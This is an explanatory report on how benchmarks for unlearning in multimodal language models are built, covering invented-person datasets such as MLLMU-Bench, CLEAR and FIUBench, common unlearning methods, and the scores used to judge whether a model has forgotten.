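# Benchmarks for Unlearning in Multimodal Language Models: How They Are Built and What They Measure

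## What is unlearning in a multimodal model, and what should a benchmark of it show?

Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the motivation comes from privacy law. Under the European Union's right to be forgotten, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but a company that has trained a large model on that data can't afford to retrain it for every request. Copyright disputes raise the same problem. Researchers studied unlearning first in classifiers and later in text-only language models. Since 2024 they have also built benchmarks for multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input (papers call them MLLMs, VLMs or LVLMs).

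In most of these benchmarks, researchers invent some people, teach a model facts about them, apply a method meant to make the model forget a few of those people, and test which questions it can still answer. How much the test shows depends on how the model retrieves a fact and on what "forget" means.

### From a face to a fact

The models in these benchmarks typically have three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of numerical vectors. A projector, usually small, converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the converted image together with the question and writes an answer. LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, is the standard example: its encoder is CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, its projector is a single trainable matrix, and its language model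 is Vicuna. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, write the chain as one formula, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{LM}\big(W(V(\text{image})),\ \text{question}\big)$$

where $V$ is the encoder, $W$ the projector and $\mathrm{LM}$ the language model.

A user can therefore ask for a fact about a person in two ways. A picture question, which papers label VQA (visual question answering), shows a face and asks, for example, where the person was born. A name question, labeled QA, gives the name in text with no image, so it does not use the encoder or the projector.

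The picture question is also harder because the model must recognise the person before it can recall the fact. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) showed 14 multimodal models pictures of things with Wikipedia entries. They excluded every case in which the model misidentified the thing, then compared the remaining answers with those of the underlying text-only language model. Eleven of the 14 did worse from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which several unlearning benchmarks use, got 19% right, compared with 30% for its text model. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the gap to the picture being recognised too late. A language model looks up facts about a named subject in its early layers, but in LLaVA-type models the picture becomes a recognisable subject only in the middle layers. Two Gemma 3 models showed no gap. These figures exclude recognition failures, which *Find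 the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck in questions about pictured entities.

An unlearning method can stop a model from recognizing a person in pictures but leave every fact in place under the person's name. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. When they applied several standard methods to picture questions, the model's accuracy fell far more on picture questions than on name questions. Here, association removal means that the model loses only the link from picture to facts, and concept removal means that it can no longer reach the facts from either the picture or the name. Researchers disagree about which one to aim for.

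### Forget set, retain set, reference model

The forget set is the part of the training data that the model should unlearn. In a benchmark about people, it usually consists of all the questions, and any pictures, about a few chosen individuals. The retain set is the rest of the training data, which the model should still answer correctly. The reference model, also called the gold model or the retain model, is trained in the same way but only on the retain set.

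Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, put the goal formally. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full data, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. Training on everything gives the original model $M_o = A(D)$, and the reference model is $A(D_r)$. An unlearning procedure $U$ starts from $M_o$ and should produce a model that is statistically close to the reference. Close means that for every set $R$ of possible outcomes (parameters or answers),

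$$P[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[U(M_o, D, D_f) \in R] + \delta$$

and that the same inequality holds with the two sides swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, for example, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. With both at zero, unlearning matches retraining exactly. The definition compares distributions because training is random: two reference models with different random seeds will already differ somewhat.

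### Three standards of success

One standard of success is matching the reference model, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that only this should be called "machine unlearning". Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Under this standard, the model must lose that improvement too, to the extent that a model trained without the data would lack it. However, if facts in the data to be forgotten also appear in the retained data, the reference model can answer questions about them, so the unlearned model is allowed to as well.

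Retraining a frontier model without one person's data is too expensive for anyone to do just to get a reference model. Yoon and colleagues accept this and ask researchers either to state a substitute for the reference model or to describe their goal as something other than unlearning.

A much easier standard is that the model fails to answer. Many papers adopt it by counting a drop in correct answers on the forget set as success. This is reasonable if the danger is that users extract someone's address, since a model that reliably withholds the address removes that danger. Yoon and colleagues grant that this standard is often enough when the aim is only to control output. But it reveals little about what information remains in the model. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about a person passes, though a model never trained on data about that person would more likely guess.

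Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (FIUBench), trained a model to refuse private questions about pictured people. The model stopped answering them, and its performance elsewhere fell only slightly. They then ran membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to judge whether it trained on given data, and concluded that the model still held the private knowledge. Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, similarly object that an earlier study of unlearning in multimodal models relied on safety datasets, which test whether a model suppresses harmful output, not whether particular data has been removed from it.

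The remaining standard is that nobody can recover the knowledge. The tester tries to get the answer back, for instance by rewording the question, compressing the model's weights, or relearning, which means fine-tuning the model a little further. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) fine-tunes the model on paragraphs about the forgotten topic that leave out the answers to the test questions. If accuracy on those questions rises anyway, the knowledge was presumably still in the weights.

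No finite set of attacks can fully establish that a model meets this standard. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on questions about the same entities in a different format did not bring the forgotten answers back, but fine-tuning on questions in the same format about different entities did. A tester who had tried only the first kind of data would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, treats complete and irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee. Yoon and colleagues point out that recovery is evidence of leftover knowledge only if the same fine-tuning does not teach the reference model the answers equally well.

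The terms "removal" and "suppression" distinguish these outcomes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) bases the distinction on whether a method targets the data's influence on the model's parameters or the model's outputs. This report uses a version that is more practical for judging results. Suppression means that the model stops giving an answer although the knowledge can still be recovered, and removal means that the knowledge can't be recovered by any route tested.

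Images give people more ways to get at information a model was meant to forget. Someone who can no longer get an answer by showing a face can try the name, a different photograph, or a request for a caption. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) starts from the same concern, that forgetting achieved through text may not carry over to images, or the reverse. A multimodal benchmark that used only the questions from unlearning would not detect information that people could still get in these other ways.

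### TOFU and the two-stage recipe

Most multimodal benchmarks copy their design from a text-only one, *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset consists of profiles of 200 invented authors, written by GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs for each.

Maini and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs for five epochs, or passes through the data. On Llama-2-7B this raised ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.36 to 0.98. The unlearning method under test must then make the fine-tuned model forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (the forget set), using an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the size of that set. Maini and colleagues compare the result statistically with a reference model fine-tuned on only the other authors, and check separately that the unlearned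 model can still answer questions about the retained authors, real authors and the world in general.

None of the four methods tested did well. Even with only two authors to forget, a statistical test easily distinguished the unlearned models from the reference model. With larger forget sets, some models came close to the reference, but by then they had become unusable.

Using invented authors puts no real person's data at risk, as *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) notes. It also means the model could have learned the facts only from the fine-tuning data, so a correct answer after unlearning can't come from a web page the model saw earlier. Maini and colleagues' first, loosely worded prompt produced authors born mostly between 1970 and 1980, with book titles full of "echoes" and "shadows". These patterns are typical of GPT-4, and other models might be able to guess them too, so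 Maini and colleagues then fixed each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other attributes in advance.

The third reason, probably the most important for measurement, is that the reference model becomes practical to train. A researcher can take the same pretrained model and repeat only the short fine-tuning, on 180 to 198 authors instead of 200. For a real person whose information is scattered through the pretraining data, the researcher would have to repeat the pretraining.

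The setup is meant to imitate a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article, the kind of person Maini and colleagues expect to ask for deletion. But it may make unlearning methods look more effective than they are. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that facts learned in a brief fine-tuning are easier to undo than facts learned in pretraining.

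The same procedure can be used with images with few changes. FIUBench pairs synthetic faces with invented private details and fine-tunes the model on questions about the pictures. CLEAR adds faces to TOFU's fictitious authors.

### The unlearning methods

The same dozen or so methods recur across the benchmarks, most of them borrowed from text-only work.

Gradient ascent (GA) runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, changing the weights so that the correct answers become less likely. Nothing in it protects other knowledge. Gradient difference (GD, GA-Diff or GADiff) adds normal training on the retain set. Its loss, as Maini and colleagues write it, is

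$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

where $S_F$ is the forget set, $S_R$ the retain set, $w$ the model's weights, and $L$ the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, which is low when the model finds them likely. Minimising $L_{\text{diff}}$ pushes the forget-set loss up and the retain-set loss down. The first term has no floor, so a method can keep improving its score by wrecking the model; the version in CLEAR puts an adjustable weight on the second term. KL minimisation keeps the ascent but replaces the second term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. LLMU combines ascent, substitute answers for the forget questions, and the same kind of penalty.

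*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a drop-in fix for gradient ascent. NPO treats the forget-set answers as dispreferred responses, and its updates weaken once the model has moved far enough from its starting point. Descriptions of the reference model differ. Chew and colleagues describe it as the model before unlearning, whereas Liu and colleagues and Huo and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. The second version seems generous to NPO, since it gives the method access to the model it is supposed to approximate.

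Refusal training replaces the answers in the forget set with phrases like "I don't know", and usually also trains the model normally on the retain set. Papers label it IDK, PO (for preference optimisation) or RT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the refusal over the true answer. Maini and colleagues tried DPO on TOFU and found it unstable.

SCRUB, from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. It trains a student to match the teacher's predictions on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. RMU, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, pushes the model's internal activations for forget data toward a random vector and keeps those for retain data near the original model's.

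Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. *SoK* classifies gradient ascent as a method intended for removal because it changes the weights, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression because it optimises only the likelihood of particular answers. Under either label, finding out whether the knowledge was removed requires trying to recover it.

Two of the methods are designed specifically for multimodal models. MANU, by Liu and colleagues, scores each neuron by its importance for the forget set relative to the retain set, using both picture and text-only inputs, and sets the weights of the top-scoring neurons to zero. MMUnlearner, by Huo and colleagues, adds a mask to gradient difference so that the forgetting step changes only weights that matter at least as much for the picture questions about the target as for the knowledge to keep, which includes the name questions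 about the same target. MMUnlearner therefore aims at association removal, and a benchmark that also requires the model to forget the facts when asked by name will count its intended result as a failure.

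## How are invented people turned into forget sets and retain sets?

To test these methods, researchers need people a model can't have already learned about. TOFU uses invented authors for text, but a multimodal benchmark also needs a face for each person, so its designers must decide how to pair faces with facts. In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) started with a face and had a language model write a matching biography. For CLEAR, Dontsov and colleagues started with TOFU's existing biographies and looked for matching faces. For FIUBench, Ma and colleagues paired faces and records at random. The choice affects how much a model can infer about a person who was never in its training data.

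### MLLMU-Bench: profiles written for a face

Liu and colleagues took portraits from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a website of realistic faces generated by the neural network StyleGAN. They chose 500 by hand, rejecting any with noise or visible flaws. They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, to write a profile for each portrait, including a birthplace, job, salary, residence, medical conditions and some "fun facts". The prompt called for varied backgrounds, and the benchmark covers 70 countries and 145 occupations. Human experts checked that each portrait matched its profile.

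The paper's sample profile describes Lena Forsberg, an environmental scientist who was born in Stockholm on 16 July 1988, studied at Stockholm University, lives in Oslo and earns €62,000 a year. Her father is an electrical engineer and her mother a museum curator. She likes hiking and Swedish meatballs and has a cat named Saffron. The details fit each other, which makes Lena believable but also partly predictable. A model given only her name could reasonably guess Sweden, and then Stockholm.

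GPT-4o also wrote the questions, taking the answers directly from each profile. Liu and colleagues describe 14 questions per person, seven about the picture and seven about the name. But their published totals, 20,754 questions over 1,153 images, give 18 per image, of which ten are multiple-choice, four open-ended and four fill-in-the-blank. The images are the 500 portraits, 500 altered versions of them for testing, and 153 photographs of celebrities. The fill-in-the-blank questions supply only the person's name, on the assumption that the name is all the public already knows. On these questions, a guess from the name alone is most likely to be mistaken for memory.

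The 153 celebrities come from CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 photographs, and experts checked their details against Wikipedia. They are used to test whether unlearning invented people also damages the model's knowledge of real ones, so they are left out of the forget set.

Before any unlearning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two multimodal language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, on all 500 invented people for three epochs. They then drew 5, 10 or 15% of the people at random (25, 50 or 75 people) as the forget set and used the rest as the retain set. A separate test set repeats the forget set with new poses and reworded questions.

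### CLEAR: faces found for existing profiles

Dontsov and colleagues extracted each author's attributes from the TOFU text and generated a pool of 2,000 faces with StyleGAN2, keeping the eight best of every 32. They used a pretrained image model to estimate the age, gender and ethnicity of each face, then gave each author the closest match.

At first, the generated faces were too young to match TOFU's invented authors, who are mostly old. Dontsov and colleagues therefore used an image editor to age some of the faces. The editor tended to add glasses along with the wrinkles, so they ran a second edit to remove the glasses.

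Each question needed its own picture, so one portrait per author would have been too few. GPT-4 turned each TOFU question-answer pair into a description of a scene, and PhotoMaker, an image generator that can place a given face in new settings, generated eight versions of it. A group of fake-image detectors picked the most realistic version, and GPT-4o wrote its caption. This should have produced 4,000 pictures, but GPT refused some of the requests and TOFU contained errors, including an author with no name, so the final count is 3,770, or about 19 per author.

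The pictures come with captions, while the biographical questions are still TOFU's 4,000 text-only ones. In MLLMU-Bench, by contrast, half the questions about a person's life come with the person's portrait.

To check that the invented faces were realistic, Dontsov and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how different two collections of images are (lower means more alike). The invented faces scored 74.4 against CelebA and 69.2 against WebFace, both collections of real photographs. These scores are only slightly higher than the 62.1 between CelebA and WebFace.

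That comparison covers realism in general, not whether the 19 pictures of one author look like the same person. Huo and colleagues think they often don't. They argue that this inconsistency makes the visual features a model learns from CLEAR unstable and the course of unlearning hard to predict, so they based most of their analysis on MLLMU-Bench, where results were steadier. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) follows them and treats its CLEAR results as supplementary.

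MLLMU-Bench avoids the problem mostly by using a single portrait per person during training. But a model could then tie the facts to that image instead of the face in it. The altered portraits in the test set are meant to detect this.

CLEAR keeps TOFU's forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 people and adds two sets for measuring the side effects of unlearning, one of 150 celebrity faces matched to names and one of ordinary questions about pictures. Dontsov and colleagues mainly tested a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-7B, and they repeated some experiments on QwenVL2.

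### FIUBench: faces and records joined at random

The 400 faces in FIUBench come from SFHQ, a public collection of synthetic portraits. Ma and colleagues used a part of it with 125,754 images. To choose faces that don't resemble each other, they converted each image to a vector with CLIP, reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions, and sorted them into 400 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They then took one face from each cluster. The paper's main text describes this choice as random, but the appendix gives a formula that selects the image at the cluster's centre. The difference probably has little effect on diversity.

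The invented people should have varied faces. If two of them looked almost identical and only one was in the forget set, a model that had properly forgotten that person might also fail on the other, and the benchmark would count this as damage to retained knowledge.

Ma and colleagues took most of the facts from public data. Names, birth dates and hospital records came from a healthcare dataset, criminal histories from New York police complaints filed between 2006 and 2019, addresses from a housing dataset, and jobs and incomes from a salary list. The researchers generated phone numbers at random, removed anyone underage, and randomly assigned the health and criminal records to faces. GPT-4o then wrote 20 question-answer pairs per face, 8,000 in all.

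All of these questions include a picture. Ma and colleagues leave out questions that identify a person only by name, because they regard forgetting through text alone as a problem for text-only models. They also limit what the model should forget to information that the picture doesn't show. The user can already see the face, so making the model unable to describe it would serve no purpose and could harm its general ability to interpret images. After unlearning, the model should still describe a person's features but no longer give their name, address or medical history.

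### One person, from profile to split

Ma and colleagues print the full entry for Gina Silva, an invented person. She is a 31-year-old astronomer who lives at 0267 Martinez Divide, South Brianport, and earns $105,000 a year. She has blood type O and hypertension. In April 2022 she spent 13 days in hospital, in room 464, at a cost of $40,942.14, and received penicillin. She also has a record for petit larceny at a chain store in October 2017.

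This profile comes with a synthetic portrait, and the first printed question about it asks for the person's full name. The entry adds three rewordings of the question, a reworded correct answer, three wrong answers and a list of keywords, which contains only "gina silva". Ma and colleagues use this extra material later for their scores and attacks. The wrong answers are John Doe, Sarah Connor and Michael Smith. Two of these are men's names, so a model could rule them out from the portrait without having learned who Gina is.

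The other 19 questions cover the rest of her profile and might ask for her blood type or what she was charged with.

In the learning stage, Ma and colleagues trained two models, LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, on Gina's portrait and all 20 answers, along with the same material for 399 other people. By default, the forget set contains 5% of the people (20, with 400 questions), and the retain set contains the other 380 (with 7,600 questions). Other versions put 1% (four people) or 10% (40 people) in the forget set.

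If Gina is assigned to the forget set, so are all 20 of her questions. An answer of "type O" after unlearning then counts as a failure, though it would count as a success if she were in the retain set. Gina is no more suitable for forgetting than anyone else, so if a model does worse on the forget set than on the retain set, the unlearning method is the likely reason.

Some of the retained questions are also used for training during unlearning. When Ma and colleagues run gradient difference, they draw one random retained question for each forgotten one. With 400 forgotten questions and at most eight epochs, they make at most 3,200 draws from a pool of 7,600, so more than half of the retained questions are never used. A good score on the retain set therefore means that the method preserved answers the model did not train on during unlearning.

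### What random pairing gains and what it loses

Gina's details are harder to predict than Lena Forsberg's. Nobody could guess Gina's street from her name, or look at her portrait and infer a theft from a chain store. The main benefit of random pairing is that a model that answers correctly almost certainly learned the answer during the learning stage.

Ma and colleagues tested how much LLaVA knew before it had seen any of the data by asking it all 20 questions about each of 100 faces. Its answers contained 3.4% of the private keywords. Some of those matches were presumably luck, since a model that names one of the eight common blood types will sometimes be right. The 3.4% is therefore better read as an upper limit on prior knowledge than as an estimate of it, and it is too low for prior knowledge to explain much of what the model says after training.

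The faces in FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench were already public, so a model's pretraining data might have included some of them. This matters little, because none of them came with the invented facts. Dontsov and colleagues make a stronger argument for CLEAR. Its pictures were new when they published them, so a model can have learned those faces only from that benchmark.

The drawback of random pairing is that the facts connect to nothing else. Even the facts within Gina's profile don't fit together, since penicillin is not a treatment for hypertension. A real astronomer would appear on her employer's staff page and in her colleagues' papers, and a local newspaper might have reported the theft. A model trained on all that could infer one fact from several others, and removing one of them might disturb what it has learned about her colleagues or her university. Everything the model has learned about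 Gina comes from 20 question-answer pairs about a single image, so it can't infer her address from other facts, and there is no related knowledge that forgetting the address could damage.

In both respects, random pairing probably makes forgetting look easier than it would be for a real person. Ma and colleagues acknowledge part of this, listing as a limitation that their setup doesn't account for information learned in pretraining. Profiles written by a language model are only slightly better connected. Lena's profile, for example, gives her parents' occupations, but her parents have no profiles of their own.

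Of the three benchmarks, FIUBench gives the clearest evidence that a correct answer came from the training data. MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR contain more lifelike people, so a correct answer is sometimes an educated guess. Researchers can correct for guessing by asking the reference model the same questions. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how many questions about Lena a model should still be able to answer after forgetting her.

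### PEBench: people in scenes

Most photographs, unlike portraits, contain more than one thing to forget, and Liu and colleagues note that their benchmark lacks group pictures. *PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also lacks them, but it combines each person with an event. Xu, Zhou and colleagues invented 200 people and 40 event scenes and generated a picture of every person in every scene, 8,000 images in total.

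Xu and colleagues invented each person by randomly pairing one of 75 occupations with one of 55 birthplace regions, then adding a random age and gender. GPT-4 used these attributes to write a name and a description of the person's appearance, and it separately wrote detailed descriptions of the 40 scenes. The text-to-image generator Flux made the pictures. Xu and colleagues also tried PhotoMaker, which was used for CLEAR, but found that its characters were hard to recognise and looked unrealistic. They got better results from Flux by fixing the random seed, which determines the generator's starting noise, and by wording the prompts carefully.

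They then ran FaceNet, a face-recognition model, over the images and regenerated any in which a person's face had changed. Other models screened the pictures for blur, poor composition and mismatched backgrounds. Four people, two of whom had co-written the paper, checked the appearance of all 200 characters against the descriptions and reviewed a tenth of the images for quality.

Researchers who use PEBench can choose to make a model forget people or events. The default forget set for people contains all 800 images of 20 of the 200 people. For events, it contains 5 of the 40 scenes, or 1,000 images, since each scene has one image of each person. In both cases, Xu and colleagues split the forget set into images the unlearning method may use and held-out images of the same people or events. This is easy with 40 images per person. MLLMU-Bench has only one original portrait per person, so Liu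 and colleagues had to create altered portraits to make a similar split.

Combining a person with a scene lets researchers test whether a model that has forgotten the person can still describe the event behind them, and whether a model that has forgotten the event can still recognise who attended. Xu and colleagues found that forgetting either one did some damage to what the model knew about the other.

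PEBench doesn't give its characters life stories. A character's profession and birthplace serve only to shape their appearance, and what the model must forget about a person is the name that goes with the face. A forget set in PEBench therefore covers far less private information than one in FIUBench, which includes hospital bills and criminal records, even though PEBench has 40 times as many pictures per person. Xu and colleagues used a 7B version of LLaVA and call their reference model the goal model.

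### UMU-Bench: the same fact by picture and by name

MLLMU-Bench has equal numbers of picture questions and name questions, but the two kinds don't necessarily cover the same facts. *UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed to guarantee that they do. In a preliminary experiment on part of MLLMU-Bench, Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent once with only picture questions and once with only name questions. Each run worked reasonably well on the kind of question it used, but the model could still answer many questions of the other kind.

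Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 653 profiles, 500 of invented people and 153 of real ones, the same numbers as in MLLMU-Bench. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes it as an extension of the MLLMU-Bench setting. The benchmark has two questions for each piece of knowledge, one in text alone and one with a picture. It also has multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended tasks for every person.

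Pairing picture questions with name questions about the same facts makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose a model fails on 80% of picture questions and 40% of name questions after unlearning. If the two sets covered different facts, the gap might exist only because the facts in the picture questions were harder to learn in the first place. Using the same facts rules this out, so the gap must come from whether the model reaches them through a picture or a name.

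*UMU-Bench* puts 5, 10 or 15% of the invented material in the forget set and uses the real people only to check what else the model has lost. The published comparison of methods uses LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### The benchmarks side by side

Of the five, MLLMU-Bench is now the usual choice for testing new methods. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) and *CUSE* (2026) both evaluate on it, and *CUSE* also uses CoVUBench, which tests whether a model can forget copyrighted visual concepts. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting* uses MLLMU-Bench, UMU-Bench and CLEAR, and builds a further test from MLLMU-Bench in which requests to forget arrive one after another. A good part of the evidence on unlearning in multimodal language models therefore comes from tests on the same 500 invented people, each with one original portrait.

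Other papers address gaps in this design. *OFFSIDE* (2025) gives each person several images and lets the model forget private attributes while keeping shared ones, whereas MLLMU-Bench and FIUBench require it to forget everything about each person in the forget set. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks don't test whether someone could reconstruct a forgotten person by combining separate clues. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* uses real-world knowledge instead of invented people. All five benchmarks described here use only still images, and Dontsov and colleagues say their work doesn't cover audio or video.

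A 5% forget set means 10 people in CLEAR, 20 in FIUBench and 25 in MLLMU-Bench, so the forget percentages in the table are not directly comparable across benchmarks. The amount of material per person also varies, from a single portrait to 40 scenes.

| Benchmark | Invented people and source of faces | Images per person | Questions per person | Forget share | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
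| MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues | 500; StyleGAN portraits | 1, plus 1 altered for testing | 7 picture and 7 name (totals imply 18 per image) | 5, 10 or 15% (25, 50 or 75 people) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Idefics2-8B |
| CLEAR, Dontsov and colleagues | 200, from TOFU; StyleGAN2 faces placed in scenes by PhotoMaker | About 19, with captions | 20 name | 1, 5 or 10% (2, 10 or 20 people) | LLaVA with Llama-2-7B; QwenVL2 |
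| FIUBench, Ma and colleagues | 400; SFHQ synthetic portraits | 1 | 20 picture | 1, 5 or 10% (4, 20 or 40 people) | LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B |
| PEBench, Xu and colleagues | 200; Flux | 40, one per scene | The name and the scene, from the images | 20 people (10%) or 5 events (12.5%) | LLaVA 7B |
| UMU-Bench, Wang and colleagues | 500; extends the MLLMU-Bench setting | Included in each profile | Each fact by picture and by name | 5, 10 or 15% | LLaVA-1.5-7B |

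## What do the scores compute, and what would a perfect score look like?

Researchers score an unlearned model by asking it about the forget set. Some scores compare the model's written answer with the correct one. Others use only the probabilities the model assigns to answers that the researchers prepared in advance. The same model can appear to have forgotten the material under one kind of score but not the other.

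One question from FIUBench can illustrate most of the scores. The model sees a man's portrait and must name the medication a hospital prescribed him. The correct answer is "The person in the image was prescribed lipitor during his hospital stay." Ma and colleagues print answers from several unlearned models. After gradient ascent, the model gave the same sentence with "ibuprofen" in place of "lipitor". After refusal training, it replied, "I cannot comment on the individual featured in the image."

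### Scoring what the model writes

ROUGE-L is the version of ROUGE that TOFU and most of the multimodal benchmarks use. It starts from the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed. From its length, researchers compute

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{words in correct answer}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{words in model's answer}}$$

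$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The correct answer about the patient has 12 words, and the ibuprofen answer matches 11 of them, so its recall is 11/12, or 0.92. A model that replied only "Lipitor" would be right but would score 1/12, or 0.08.

Exact match avoids this problem by looking only for keywords. For each question, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, extract a list of keywords from the answer. The score is the average share of them that turn up in the model's reply:

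$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{keywords of question } i \text{ found in the reply}}{\text{keywords of question } i}$$

The formula in the FIUBench paper lacks the $1/N$, but the accompanying text describes an average. If "lipitor" is the only keyword for the patient's question, the scores for four possible replies are:

| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | Exact match |
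|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence with "lipitor" | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "Lipitor." | Yes | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Full sentence with "ibuprofen" | No | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| The refusal | No | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0 |

Even the refusal gets a third of the ROUGE-L points, because it shares "the", "in", "the" and "image" with the correct answer. LLaVA-Phi scored 53.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-L before it had learned anything about the invented people, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its answering in a similar format. Llama-3.2-Vision scored only 15.5, so a ROUGE-L of 50 means something quite different for each model.

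It is also unclear whether the ROUGE-L scores reported for MLLMU-Bench are recall or F1. The main text of the paper by Liu and colleagues specifies recall, but its appendix lists F1 as the version used in the experiments. The two are equal when a model's replies are as long as the correct answers, but can differ a lot when the replies are much longer.

MLLMU-Bench's fill-in-the-blank score is similar to exact match but stricter. The model receives a sentence containing the person's name and a gap, such as "[name] was prescribed ____", and the score is the percentage of gaps it fills with exactly what the profile says. Neither method recognises synonyms, so if the profile says "Lipitor", both would count its generic name, "atorvastatin", as wrong.

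A language model used as a judge can handle synonyms. Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o compare each reply with the facts and mark it from 1 to 10. They asked human experts to review its marks on 100 forget-set questions and revised the prompt until the experts agreed that the marks were accurate. Ma and colleagues have GPT-4o mini mark replies from 0 to 1, with instructions to accept paraphrases and ignore style. A judge following those instructions should accept "Lipitor" or "atorvastatin" and reject "ibuprofen".

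But a judge of this kind assesses whether an answer is right, not whether the model has forgotten. On Liu and colleagues' scale, nonsensical and inaccurate answers both get a 1, so a model that guesses ibuprofen, as an uninformed person might, can get the same mark as one that has lost the ability to write.

### Scoring the probabilities

For multiple-choice accuracy, the model picks whichever option it finds most likely,

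$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} P(y \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$$

and the score is the share of questions on which $\hat{y}$ is correct. If the patient's question offered Lipitor, ibuprofen, paracetamol and penicillin, a model that found paracetamol likeliest would get no credit, however close Lipitor came.

The truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU, uses how close it came. It divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of the right one:

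$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded version of the correct answer, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of wrong answers in the same style, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The exponent corrects for length. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 0.001, and the exponent brings it back to 0.5. Maini and colleagues reword the correct answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model trained on. TOFU uses five wrong answers per question, and FIUBench uses three.

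The table below uses made-up probabilities for the patient, already corrected for length, to show how the ratio behaves. The last column is CLEAR's probability score, the correct answer's probability divided by the total for all the options.

| Model | Lipitor | Three wrong drugs | Truth ratio $R$ | $\max(0, 1-R)$ | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
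| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.28, 0.32, 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After excessive unlearning | 0.05 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 | 5.00 | 0 | 0.06 |

The ratio is near zero when the model assigns the correct drug a much higher probability than the wrong ones. It is near one when the model assigns all four drugs about the same probability, and far above one when the correct drug gets a much lower probability than the wrong ones.

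On data the model should keep, Maini and colleagues convert the ratio to $\max(0, 1-R)$, so that higher is better and no score falls below zero. FIUBench prints the conversion as $\max(1, 1-R)$, which can't be right. Since $R$ is never negative, $1-R$ never exceeds 1, so this formula would give every model full marks, but the reported results range from 42.1 to 77.3. Ma and colleagues say they follow TOFU, so they almost certainly computed $\max(0, 1-R)$.

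On the forget set, Maini and colleagues leave the ratio as it is and treat higher as better. *Confess What You Know* (2026), a study of unlearning in text-only models, does the same. This is reasonable while the ratio rises from 0.17 towards 1, but above 1 it ranks the model in the last row of the table higher than the reference model.

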